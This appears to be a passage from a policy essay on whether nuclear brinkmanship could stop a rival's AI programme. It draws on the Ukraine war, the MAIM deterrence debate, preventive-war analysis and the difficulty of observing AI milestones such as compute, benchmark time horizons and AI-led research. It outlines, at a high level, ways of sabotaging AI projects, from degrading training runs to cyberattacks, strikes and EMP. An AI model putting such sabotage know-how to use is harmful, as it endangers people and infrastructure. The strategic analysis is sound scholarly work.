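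This was the language of brinkmanship, but talking about a danger does not create one. On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin ordered its nuclear forces into a "special mode of combat duty". American officials said they saw little change in those forces. The Pentagon postponed a routine long-range missile test so that Russia would not misread it.

Anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles continued to reach Ukraine, and on the day of Putin's order the European Union announced that it would for the first time pay for weapons. But when Poland offered in March to hand its MiG-29s to the United States for transfer to Ukraine, the Pentagon refused. Its spokesman, John Kirby, said intelligence agencies thought Russia might see the transfer as an escalation. He also said the aircraft would not add much to what Ukraine already had.

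NATO also refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, which would have meant shooting down Russian aircraft. President Biden warned that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. But in December 2021, before the invasion and the alert, he had already ruled out sending American troops to defend Ukraine. If nuclear weapons deterred him from fighting Russia, Russia's arsenal was enough to do so without the alert.

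Over the next two years Western governments repeatedly refused a weapon and later sent it.

| Weapon | What governments held back | What went ahead | Reasons officials gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiG-29 fighters | The United States rejected Poland's plan in March 2022 | Poland and Slovakia sent aircraft in spring 2023 | Risk of escalation and limited military value |
| HIMARS rocket launchers | Biden ruled out long-range rockets in May 2022 | Launchers arrived in June 2022 with rockets that could fly about 80 km | Avoiding strikes inside Russia |
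| Western battle tanks | Germany and the United States hesitated during 2022 | Both agreed to send tanks in January 2023 | Germany feared escalation and did not want to act alone; the Pentagon cited fuel and maintenance |
| F-16 fighters | Biden refused in January 2023 | European allies' aircraft arrived in summer 2024 | Cost, training time and more urgent needs |
| ATACMS missiles | The United States refused in July 2022 | A shorter-range version arrived in October 2023 and a longer-range one in spring 2024 | Fear of a third world war and low American stocks |

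Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the clearest statement about the risk of escalation in July 2022. He said Biden would not give Ukraine ATACMS, missiles with a range of up to 300 km, partly to avoid heading towards a third world war. In other cases it is hard to tell how much the fear of escalation mattered. Officials who mentioned it usually had a practical reason as well, and citing that reason can help them avoid admitting that a threat has worked.

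### The fears of autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through near Kharkiv, in the north-east, and were also advancing on Kherson in the south. On 21 September Putin called up reservists and said Russia would use all available means to defend its territory, and that this was not a bluff. Nine days later he declared four partly occupied Ukrainian regions to be Russian.

Perkovich thinks autumn 2022 was the one period of the war in Ukraine when the danger of deliberate nuclear use was plainly serious. Public and secret evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing the ground for possible use of tactical nuclear weapons against the Ukrainian advance. Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, describes a heightened fear of nuclear use in parts of the American government. The blog post *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* notes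 that William Burns, then director of the CIA, later spoke of a "genuine risk", and that the journalist Bob Woodward reported an estimate as high as 50 per cent.

Even so, the West kept supplying Ukraine. The United States announced more HIMARS launchers in early October, and Germany delivered its first modern air-defence system a week later. The United States continued to withhold ATACMS missiles, as it had before the crisis. American officials warned Russia, privately and publicly, of catastrophic consequences if it used a nuclear weapon. Ukraine kept advancing, and in November Russia withdrew its troops from the city of Kherson without using a nuclear weapon.

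The 50 per cent estimate was for a Russian nuclear attack in Ukraine, not for a nuclear war between Russia and the United States. After such an attack, the United States would still have had to decide how to respond. American leaders might therefore have accepted a high chance of an attack in Ukraine while thinking a nuclear war with Russia much less likely. They were frightened by evidence that Russian generals might deliberately use nuclear weapons, and much less by Russia's many warnings that events could get out of control.

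### The exercises and new doctrine of 2024

On 6 May 2024 Russia announced exercises with tactical nuclear weapons. It described them as a response to Western threats, after President Macron of France had refused to rule out sending troops to Ukraine and the British foreign secretary had said Ukraine could use British weapons inside Russia. The first stage began on 21 May, near Ukraine.

About nine days later, Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American weapons at targets inside Russia for the first time. American officials said Ukraine needed to hit the forces attacking Kharkiv from just across the border. Germany gave similar permission the next day. Biden still banned the use of ATACMS inside Russia, and France did not openly send combat troops. The exercises may have helped keep those limits in place, but they did not stop Western governments from allowing the cross-border strikes, the change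 with the most immediate military value.

Ukraine then asked to use longer-range missiles inside Russia. On 12 September Putin said that this would put NATO at war with Russia, because Ukraine would need Western satellite data and personnel. Later that month he announced changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine, the official statement of when it might use nuclear weapons. Russia would now treat an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. The changes also lowered the threshold for nuclear retaliation against a conventional attack, from a threat to the existence of the Russian state to a critical threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

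Biden did not give permission until mid-November, after the American election. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, had argued in September that no single weapon would decide the war and that Russia had already moved many of its aircraft out of ATACMS range. When Biden changed his mind, officials pointed to North Korea's decision to send thousands of soldiers to fight for Russia. Putin signed the new doctrine on 19 November, and Ukraine fired ATACMS into Russia the same day. It fired British Storm Shadow missiles into Russia the next day.

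Russia answered on 21 November by firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry a nuclear warhead, but this one did not. SWP's *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*, a data set from a German research institute, would count this first use as an implicit nuclear signal. Moscow gave Washington about half an hour's warning so that nobody would mistake the launch for a nuclear attack. The warning was sensible, but it also reduced the risk that would have made the launch useful for brinkmanship. American officials said they saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture and no reason to change their own.

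### Russia's threats after Biden

The sharpest interruption in American aid came in March 2025, when Trump suspended military deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week. He had just accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, of gambling with a third world war. But his officials said the purpose was to push Ukraine into negotiations, and Trump had criticised aid to Ukraine for years. The change of president therefore explains the suspension at least as well as Russian nuclear threats do.

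*The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) argues that Russian threats succeeded in limiting Biden's military support but had backfired by late October 2025, when they failed to intimidate Trump. Some of the evidence supports this. In August 2025 Trump responded to nuclear taunts from Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, by saying he had moved two submarines closer to Russia. After Russia announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo in October, he said the United States would resume nuclear testing. But that same month he declined to give Ukraine Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can reach Moscow. He said America needed them and that sending them could mean escalation.

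Ukraine had also become harder to deter. In June 2025 it smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack bases for bombers that form part of Russia's nuclear force. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) treats the attack as a sign that the threat of nuclear retaliation now deters less than it did.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces lapsed in February 2026 without a successor. By August, Russia was stepping up its nuclear signalling again, and the Pentagon was considering a larger role for tactical nuclear weapons in its plans, according to *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* (Aris, 2026).

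### Stopping an activity that moves in small steps

Russia's nuclear arsenal probably helped to deter NATO from entering the war in Ukraine. Its threats also seem to have delayed some steps by months, such as sending ATACMS missiles or allowing their use inside Russia. But the threats did not compel Western governments to stop the weapons supplies they had already begun. Between 2022 and 2024, those governments sent more powerful weapons and loosened the rules for using them.

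Western governments could keep sending Ukraine more powerful weapons partly because each step was small. It would have made no sense for Russia to risk its own destruction in a nuclear war over one more rocket launcher or another 100 km of range. Each time a government took such a step and Russia did not carry out its threat, the next warning became easier to discount.

A state that tried to stop a rival's AI programme would face a similar problem, because AI programmes also advance through many small decisions. In some ways its task would be harder than Russia's. Western leaders wanted Ukraine to survive, but few thought their own countries' survival depended on the next shipment of missiles. The leaders of a state that is ahead in AI may believe their country's security depends on keeping that lead. Russia also usually knew which weapons were coming, because Western governments argued about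 each new one in public for months.

Those months helped Russia somewhat. By the time Ukraine could fire ATACMS across the border, many of the aircraft it had hoped to destroy had moved out of range. A lagging state that only slowed its rival's AI programme would need an equally good use for the time.

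## The arguments over nuclear risk and AI rivalry since 2025

Most recent writing about stopping a rival's AI is about sabotage, with nuclear war as a possible accidental result. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that if a rival tried to build superintelligence alone, any great power lagging behind would try to disable the project first, because it would see either outcome as a threat to its survival. If the rival lost control of its AI, every country would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate the others.

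Hendrycks and colleagues called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and expected it to discourage bids for dominance. They think the great powers are already in this position and want governments to make it more stable. Their argument covers Russia as well as China. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same case and adds that Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first, would not stand by while the United States gained a monopoly.

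### From sabotage to wider hostilities

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects and then secretly interfere with them, for example by degrading a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the power plants or cooling systems of data centres with malicious code. Some leaders might then consider bombing the data centres, although Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary. In dire circumstances, a state might widen hostilities by climbing the existing escalation ladders between great powers or by threatening assets unrelated to AI.

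They say very little about this last stage, where a lagging state might use shared risk because the existing escalation ladders between nuclear powers end in nuclear war. They do not discuss whether the lagging state could raise that risk deliberately, or how much risk would make the leading state stop.

Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks the ladder fails well before that point. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy the other side's AI programme is therefore a threat to start a nuclear war, and the other side will not believe it. He also thinks that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that a state could block the attack if it had already reached superintelligence.

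He had raised similar doubts in an earlier commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would require both sides to stand ready to do so and to watch each other with a suspicion close to paranoia.

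The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to achieve. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that computing power is currently very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney counts a six-month delay as a success, and achieving that might not take hundreds of strikes. But the leading state could respond by moving its work underground or spreading it over many sites, which would strengthen Mazarr's objection.

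His objection also applies only to threats of deliberate destruction. A state that relied on shared risk would not have to destroy the programme. It could damage one data centre, or send its submarines to sea, and leave its rival to worry about what might happen next. Delaney notes that if China fired its long-range missiles at American data centres, Washington apparently could not tell that they carried conventional warheads, so an attack meant to be limited could look like the start of a nuclear war. Schelling's driver needed a speed that was frightening but still survivable, and such an attack would probably create far too much shared risk at once.

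### Is there a moment worth a crisis?

Another reason Mazarr rejects brinkmanship is that he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. An AI might become superhuman at writing software years before it could reliably direct biological research, and a brilliant weapon design would still need factories to produce it. If so, neither government would face a single moment at which it had to act or accept defeat. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

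He therefore proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch those programmes closely, keep investing in their own, and prepare their societies for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium". The essay's bluntest warning, that brinkmanship would encourage secrecy, arms racing and unstable crises, comes from a summary he asked ChatGPT to write. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and their strategy does not try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

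In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered earlier critics of MAIM. They distinguish today's AI-assisted research from what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does the research with no human involvement. They think such a recursion is the most plausible route to AI dominance, and that a rival could consider building superintelligence an act of war. Mazarr accepts that his argument would weaken if leaders saw a single profound threshold ahead. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast AI will improve, and each side could be right about a different future.

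### Fearon's auction

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, asks instead what a state with AGI could force a nuclear-armed state to do. His answer is very little, at least on matters that the weaker state considers vital.

Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's army to be able to destroy its enemy's cities. Fearon follows Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed the world mainly by removing this requirement. A country with nuclear weapons can lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities, so its safety no longer depends on having as many soldiers or factories as its rival.

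He compares older great-power conflict to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful fighter tends to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, or by using a few nuclear weapons and suffering the retaliation. The weaker side can still raise its bid after losing on the battlefield.

If AGI gave the United States drones that could defeat the Chinese army in a month, China would lose a contest decided by military strength alone. But Beijing could still move its missile launchers out of their bases, prepare them to fire and let the danger of nuclear war grow as the invaders advanced. Washington would then have to decide how much risk of losing its own cities it would accept to conquer China. Its answer would depend at least as much on what each side had at stake as on the quality of the drones. Fearon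 gives the example of Kim Jong Un, who plausibly cares more about keeping power than the United States, China or South Korea care about ending his family's rule.

This is the kind of contest that Powell modelled, and Fearon uses it to argue that wealth and better weapons do not give a state much control over a nuclear-armed rival. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani agree. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, but can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. He says nuclear weapons set an upper limit on coercion. A powerful state can push hard over trade or minor disputes, but it risks nuclear escalation if it threatens a nuclear state's territory or the survival of that state's government.

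A state that falls behind in AI might be safe from invasion but still lose most of its influence abroad. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect a state with AGI to win proxy wars much more easily, because its rivals could not credibly threaten nuclear war over them. They think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world.

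### Keeping the ability to bid

The auction also depends on the lagging state's arsenal surviving. Fearon thinks a determined state could protect its arsenal even against a rival with AGI. The state could send launch orders using random codes printed on paper, which no computer could steal over a network, and load targets into its missiles before launch so that they needed no further instructions. It could also hide weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. A colleague, Andrew Lim, suggested to him that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China could put them in Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.

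Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he doubts this will happen. He thinks it is impossible to discuss policy sensibly with anyone who assumes AI could have every imaginable power. On that assumption, he says, the only rational course would be to destroy all such research everywhere immediately.

Winter-Levy is less confident about timing. If AI improves faster than governments can adapt, an arsenal could become vulnerable for a while, and its owner might not know. The owner could see new underwater sensors or missile defences, but not a sudden improvement in how American computers analysed existing satellite pictures. He also explains why AI could matter in a nuclear contest without making a disarming strike possible. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a rival's weapons would be pointless, because the rest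 would still be devastating. But American policymakers have long considered losing two cities very different from losing twenty. If AI let the United States limit the damage to that extent, its threats to escalate would become more believable. In Powell's terms, it would have a higher critical risk, and the lagging state would have to bid more.

Measures that protect an arsenal can also make it more dangerous. Winter-Levy mentions launchers driving faster, commanders communicating less and governments letting junior officers decide when to fire. Goldstein and Salib add "dead hand" systems, which would launch weapons automatically unless someone regularly sent a coded message to stop them. A frightened state might also hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it if a rival tried to destroy it. The explosion might ruin the world's climate.

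A dead hand resembles Schelling's black box more closely than an ordinary alert does, because it can start a war without a human decision. But a state would build one to make sure it could retaliate, and would want to keep the chance of a malfunction low. To use it for brinkmanship, which Goldstein and Salib do not suggest, the state would have to tell its rival about that chance and offer to dismantle the system once the AI programme stopped.

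### Resisting domination and stopping development

Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all describe how a weaker state can resist. Fearon writes that coercive threats on important matters "can be countered with nuclear risk". If the leading state uses its AI to demand territory or a change of government, the lagging state can make that demand dangerous. This is deterrence, because the lagging state acts only if the leading state makes such a demand.

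Stopping an AI programme that is already running requires compellence, and none of the three argues that a lagging state could or should attempt it.

Resisting an invasion and stopping a rival's AI programme involve different stakes, so the argument that the side that cares more should win does not apply to both in the same way. When a government resists an invasion, its leaders are defending their country and probably their lives, while the attacker can withdraw. When a lagging state tries to stop a rival's AI programme, the rival is defending something it already has, and the harm that the lagging state fears is only a forecast that its own experts may dispute.

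North Korea's example supports Fearon's case about resistance and suggests that compellence is difficult. As he points out, America's huge advantage in warheads and conventional forces has given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim family stop developing nuclear weapons. Washington wanted a nuclear-armed government to abandon a programme which that government considered essential to its security. A state lagging in AI would want the same thing from the leading state, and would usually have less power to demand it.

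MAIM falls somewhere between deterring a rival and demanding that it stop. Hendrycks and colleagues call it deterrence, and the word fits if the threat is aimed at a final bid for dominance that nobody has yet begun. If the leading state thinks the threat already forbids its ordinary research, it will take the threat as a demand to stop. Its interpretation depends on where the lagging state draws the line and whether that line is clear to both sides.

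If Fearon is right, the lagging state also has less reason to try compellence. He writes mainly for Americans who fear that China will get AGI first, and tells them that this fear does not justify costly or extreme measures. The same advice applies to a Chinese government that fears American AGI. It can let the American programme continue and save its nuclear threats for an actual attempt at domination, when they would be much more credible.

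Under the formula for critical risk, the risk of nuclear war that a lagging state will accept to halt its rival's AI programme depends on what it expects the rival to do if the programme continues. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state values a halt at 100 and nuclear war at −1,100. If the programme continues, the rival may leave it alone, which is worth 80, or dominate it, which is worth −500. The more likely the state thinks domination is, the greater the risk of war it will accept.

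| Chance of domination if the programme continues | Average value of letting it continue | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −210 | 26% |
| 10% | 22 | 6.5% |
| 0% | 80 | 1.7% |

A government fully persuaded by Fearon would accept less than a fifteenth of the risk that a badly frightened one would. His argument should also make the leading state value its programme less, because a lead is worth less if it cannot bring domination. But the leading state also wants AI for medicine, economic growth and profit, and Fearon gives it no reason to value those less. The lagging state would start a crisis mostly out of fear, so his argument probably weakens its resolve more. If Fearon is wrong, the lagging state's fear is justified, but it has to act while its arsenal still works.

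### What would make a government run the risk

Burdette and Demelash built a framework of the variables that make governments more likely to start a preventive war, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming more powerful. They applied it to three scenarios involving AGI and found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. RAND later published the analysis as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, with the same main finding.

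Whether the AI race makes war more likely depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. The newsletter Import AI summed up the answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". A government considering an attack would have to judge how far and how soon AGI would shift the balance of power, and whether the first state to build it could stay ahead. It would also have to believe that an attack would stop its rival from gaining that advantage. A leader who doubted any of these things could reasonably decide to wait.

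Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This suggests that the leading state may be the more likely attacker, and that it could become more dangerous after it builds AGI, when the lagging state is about to catch up. But they studied war, and a government that would reject a war might still accept a small risk of one, so their low estimate of the likelihood of war does not settle whether a lagging state would try brinkmanship.

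Other evidence suggests that leaders would be cautious. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete experience of it. Winter-Levy similarly argues that every government knows what nuclear war would look like, but nobody knows what it would be like to live in a world where another country had won the AI race, or whether it would really be so bad. If the leader of a lagging state is unsure how bad losing the race would be, they will hesitate to run much risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

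In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call the worst fear of America's rivals "trampling", meaning that the United States would use AI to end their existence as independent states. They write that a government that feared this could see escalation to nuclear war as a risk worth taking. But they have in mind a state that attacks to stop American AI and accepts the nuclear risk as a consequence, and they do not discuss one that raises the risk to frighten Washington.

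They propose that the United States promise restraint and make the promise believable. It could commit itself publicly, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI systems' behaviour. The most ambitious options would make violating that sovereignty difficult or impossible, even if a later president wanted to.

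Patell and Guest give two reasons why such promises might fail. A penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich and powerful. And a government that means well now might change its mind, or lose an election, before it gains that power. Hendrycks and Khoja go further in AI Frontiers. They think American assurances about superintelligence would not comfort Russia at all.

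A promise does not have to remove all doubt, however. Rivals are also unsure whether AI can bring such an advantage and whether the United States will achieve it. In the example above, an assurance that cut the perceived chance of domination from 50 to 10 per cent would reduce the lagging state's critical risk from 26 to 6.5 per cent. Patell and Guest think such partial reassurance may be achievable. The leading state would also give up far less by offering it than by stopping its programme.

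### Has anyone proposed it?

Nobody appears to have published a full analysis of deliberately raising shared nuclear risk to stop a rival's AI programme. Several writers touch on the idea but focus on other responses. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* says China would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action, and suggests limited strikes or cyberattacks. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that states might consider nuclear options before a rival's AI becomes decisive, but uses this to argue for developing AI jointly.

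Another forum post, *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, makes the most explicit proposal. It calls for a worldwide moratorium on AI development and says that enforcing it would probably require the threat of "eventual nuclear repercussions". Like other threats of deliberate nuclear punishment, this one would be suicidal to carry out. But it is meant to keep states from breaking an agreement they have already made, which is easier than making them stop without one.

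Delaney's essay comes closest to a proper analysis. He asks how likely it is that attacks or threats by China would stop the United States from building superintelligence alone, and he divides the question into three parts, each assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | About 70% |
| China then acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
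| The United States backs down rather than risk a third world war | About 60% |

The probabilities of the three claims multiply to about 25 per cent. The first two, which have a joint probability of 42 per cent, already imply a six-month delay by Delaney's own definition. The third claim adds that Washington gives way.

His list of possible Chinese actions ranges from cyberattacks and hired saboteurs to the assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes and, at the extreme, nuclear weapons. China could use small nuclear weapons against AI facilities, or explode a few high above the United States to create an electromagnetic pulse that would damage power grids and electronics across the country and might set AI back by years. He considers the nuclear options much less likely than the others.

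Delaney thinks a gradual climb up this list could be persuasive. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might ignore another. A series of increasingly serious actions would be harder to dismiss, and each would leave time to negotiate before the next. Russia's experience over Ukraine suggests this works only if the actions actually become more serious.

He also gives reasons why the United States might yield. Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a settlement that left both countries strong would meet most of their government's aims. China could offer to slow its own AI work in return. Washington could also say it was stopping because of its own safety concerns, to avoid the humiliation that Schelling thought made compellence so difficult. But American hawks might prefer escalation to anything that looked like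 surrender, and a government tempted by lasting dominance might accept more risk.

These considerations are sensible, but Delaney's 60 per cent estimate that the United States would acquiesce reflects more than shared nuclear risk. It rests partly on the expectation that China could damage American AI fairly effectively without nuclear weapons. If sabotage had already crippled American data centres, Washington would have less to lose by agreeing to stop. A separate estimate would be needed for a lagging state that could do little damage and whose only leverage was the danger of an unintended war.

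## Whether nuclear risk can be tied to an AI milestone

A lagging state whose only leverage is the danger of an unintended war has to tie that danger to something its rival is doing. In October 1962 Khrushchev knew that the blockade and the alerts were about the missiles in Cuba, and knew what removing them would involve. With AI, the danger would be tied to a milestone, a stage of development at which the threat is meant to take effect. China might announce that its missile forces will go on alert if an American company automates half of its AI research, and will stand down when the company stops.

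Both governments would have to be able to tell when the company had reached that point. The alert would have to make Washington worry about this particular dispute, and Washington would have to be able to stop the work in a way Beijing could check.

### Data centres and training runs

Data centres are the easiest part of an AI programme to watch. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja describe them as so large and hot that companies could not easily put them underground to escape attack. Cottier and Bye put the computing power of Colossus 2 at the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. If Beijing set the threshold at two million, its analysts could see the new halls being built long before anyone switched on the chips.

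Unlike a missile site, however, a data centre has many purposes. A company can use the same chips to train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. A site's computing capacity is also uncertain. Cottier and Bye's likely range for the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site was so wide that a foreign government with a limit of 100,000 H100s could not tell whether Huawei had passed it.

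Training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, is closer to what the lagging state fears. But the calculations happen inside the building, so an outsider can only work out an upper limit from the number of chips and the time available. A cap on training compute would also go out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A cap set just low enough to rule out a dangerous system today would, in two years, allow a system that would now take nine times as much compute as the cap permits. The lagging state would have to keep lowering the cap, and its rival could fairly complain that the demand kept growing.

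Jason Ross Arnold makes this argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). His example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop and needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold would still have intelligence services watch chips and buildings, but he thinks new algorithms, new designs and better use of data may matter just as much, and none of these shows up in satellite images.

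### Test scores

The record on Epoch AI's index of AI ability, which anyone can look up, stood at 174 in November 2026, but that number means little to a head of government. The "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is easier to grasp. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models managed about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

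If the lagging state drew its line at 40 hours, a working week, the leading models would cross it in about two months at that pace. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however he ran the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the ordinary differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true horizon could then be 12 or 62 hours rather than 27, so the models might have crossed the 40-hour line two months ago or still be six months short of it.

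Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

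A more serious objection is that the tests favour work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically checked answers, and warned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that its staff judged none of the results useful. A large part of research is choosing what to investigate next, which cannot be marked automatically.

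Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. Both measured the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models of early September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while the companies' data suggested roughly ten minutes. If Naam is right, a state that relied on the benchmarks could start a nuclear crisis over systems that still needed frequent help from people. Other company data look stronger. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks in one area. A 46 per cent success rate on tasks of that length is compatible with an 80 per cent success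 rate on ten-minute tasks, but the two figures would give a government very different impressions of what AI can do.

### How much of the research AI does

The lagging state mainly fears that AI will take over AI research and its rival will pull away. The most relevant milestone would therefore be based on a direct measure of how much AI research AI now leads, and Anthropic publishes one. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reported that the company's model, Claude, led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

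To produce that number, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude then looked into how people did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role in it on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, adds that AI was at least an active collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

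A Chinese official could read those figures on the day Anthropic released them. But they come from one company, which chose the method and used its own product for the grading. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic assessment of its risk from automated research, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the danger.

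The share of research work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds research up. Anthropic let outside evaluators see confidential data and interview staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the difference. If Beijing had set its milestone at a doubling of the pace, even METR could not have told it whether Anthropic had reached it.

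Anthropic has its own milestone, a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, but later the same month Naam described the company as still expecting to reach a doubling soon. Cotra and Naam share a language, and Cotra's employer has privileged access. Two hostile governments would have a much harder time agreeing on whether a milestone had been reached.

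The evidence from Google DeepMind is even more confusing. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant speed-up in the lab's progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and Google credited the new model's unusually good results to more computing power and investment. On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

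Both statements may be accurate. The newspaper uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and a lab could rely heavily on such help without its overall pace changing much. The situation may also have changed in a few weeks. But a foreign analyst would have to decide whether to trust the cautious document or the confident interview more, knowing that companies have commercial reasons to sound advanced.

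### What laboratories keep to themselves

All of this concerns information that companies chose to release. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

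The statement does not suggest that military launch networks are at risk. But a government worried about such networks would badly want to know that its rival's AI could do this, and it could not have learned that from chip counts or published benchmarks. A careful observer might have guessed that something was happening on 2 December, when the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards. That gave three days' notice of a danger, but did not reveal which models had found the weaknesses or what else they could do.

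Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also released inside information. According to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), he published training results for the company's internal models, including an unreleased one, and warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of new AI as early as 2027. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when internal models are included, so someone who tracked only public releases could reasonably have missed it.

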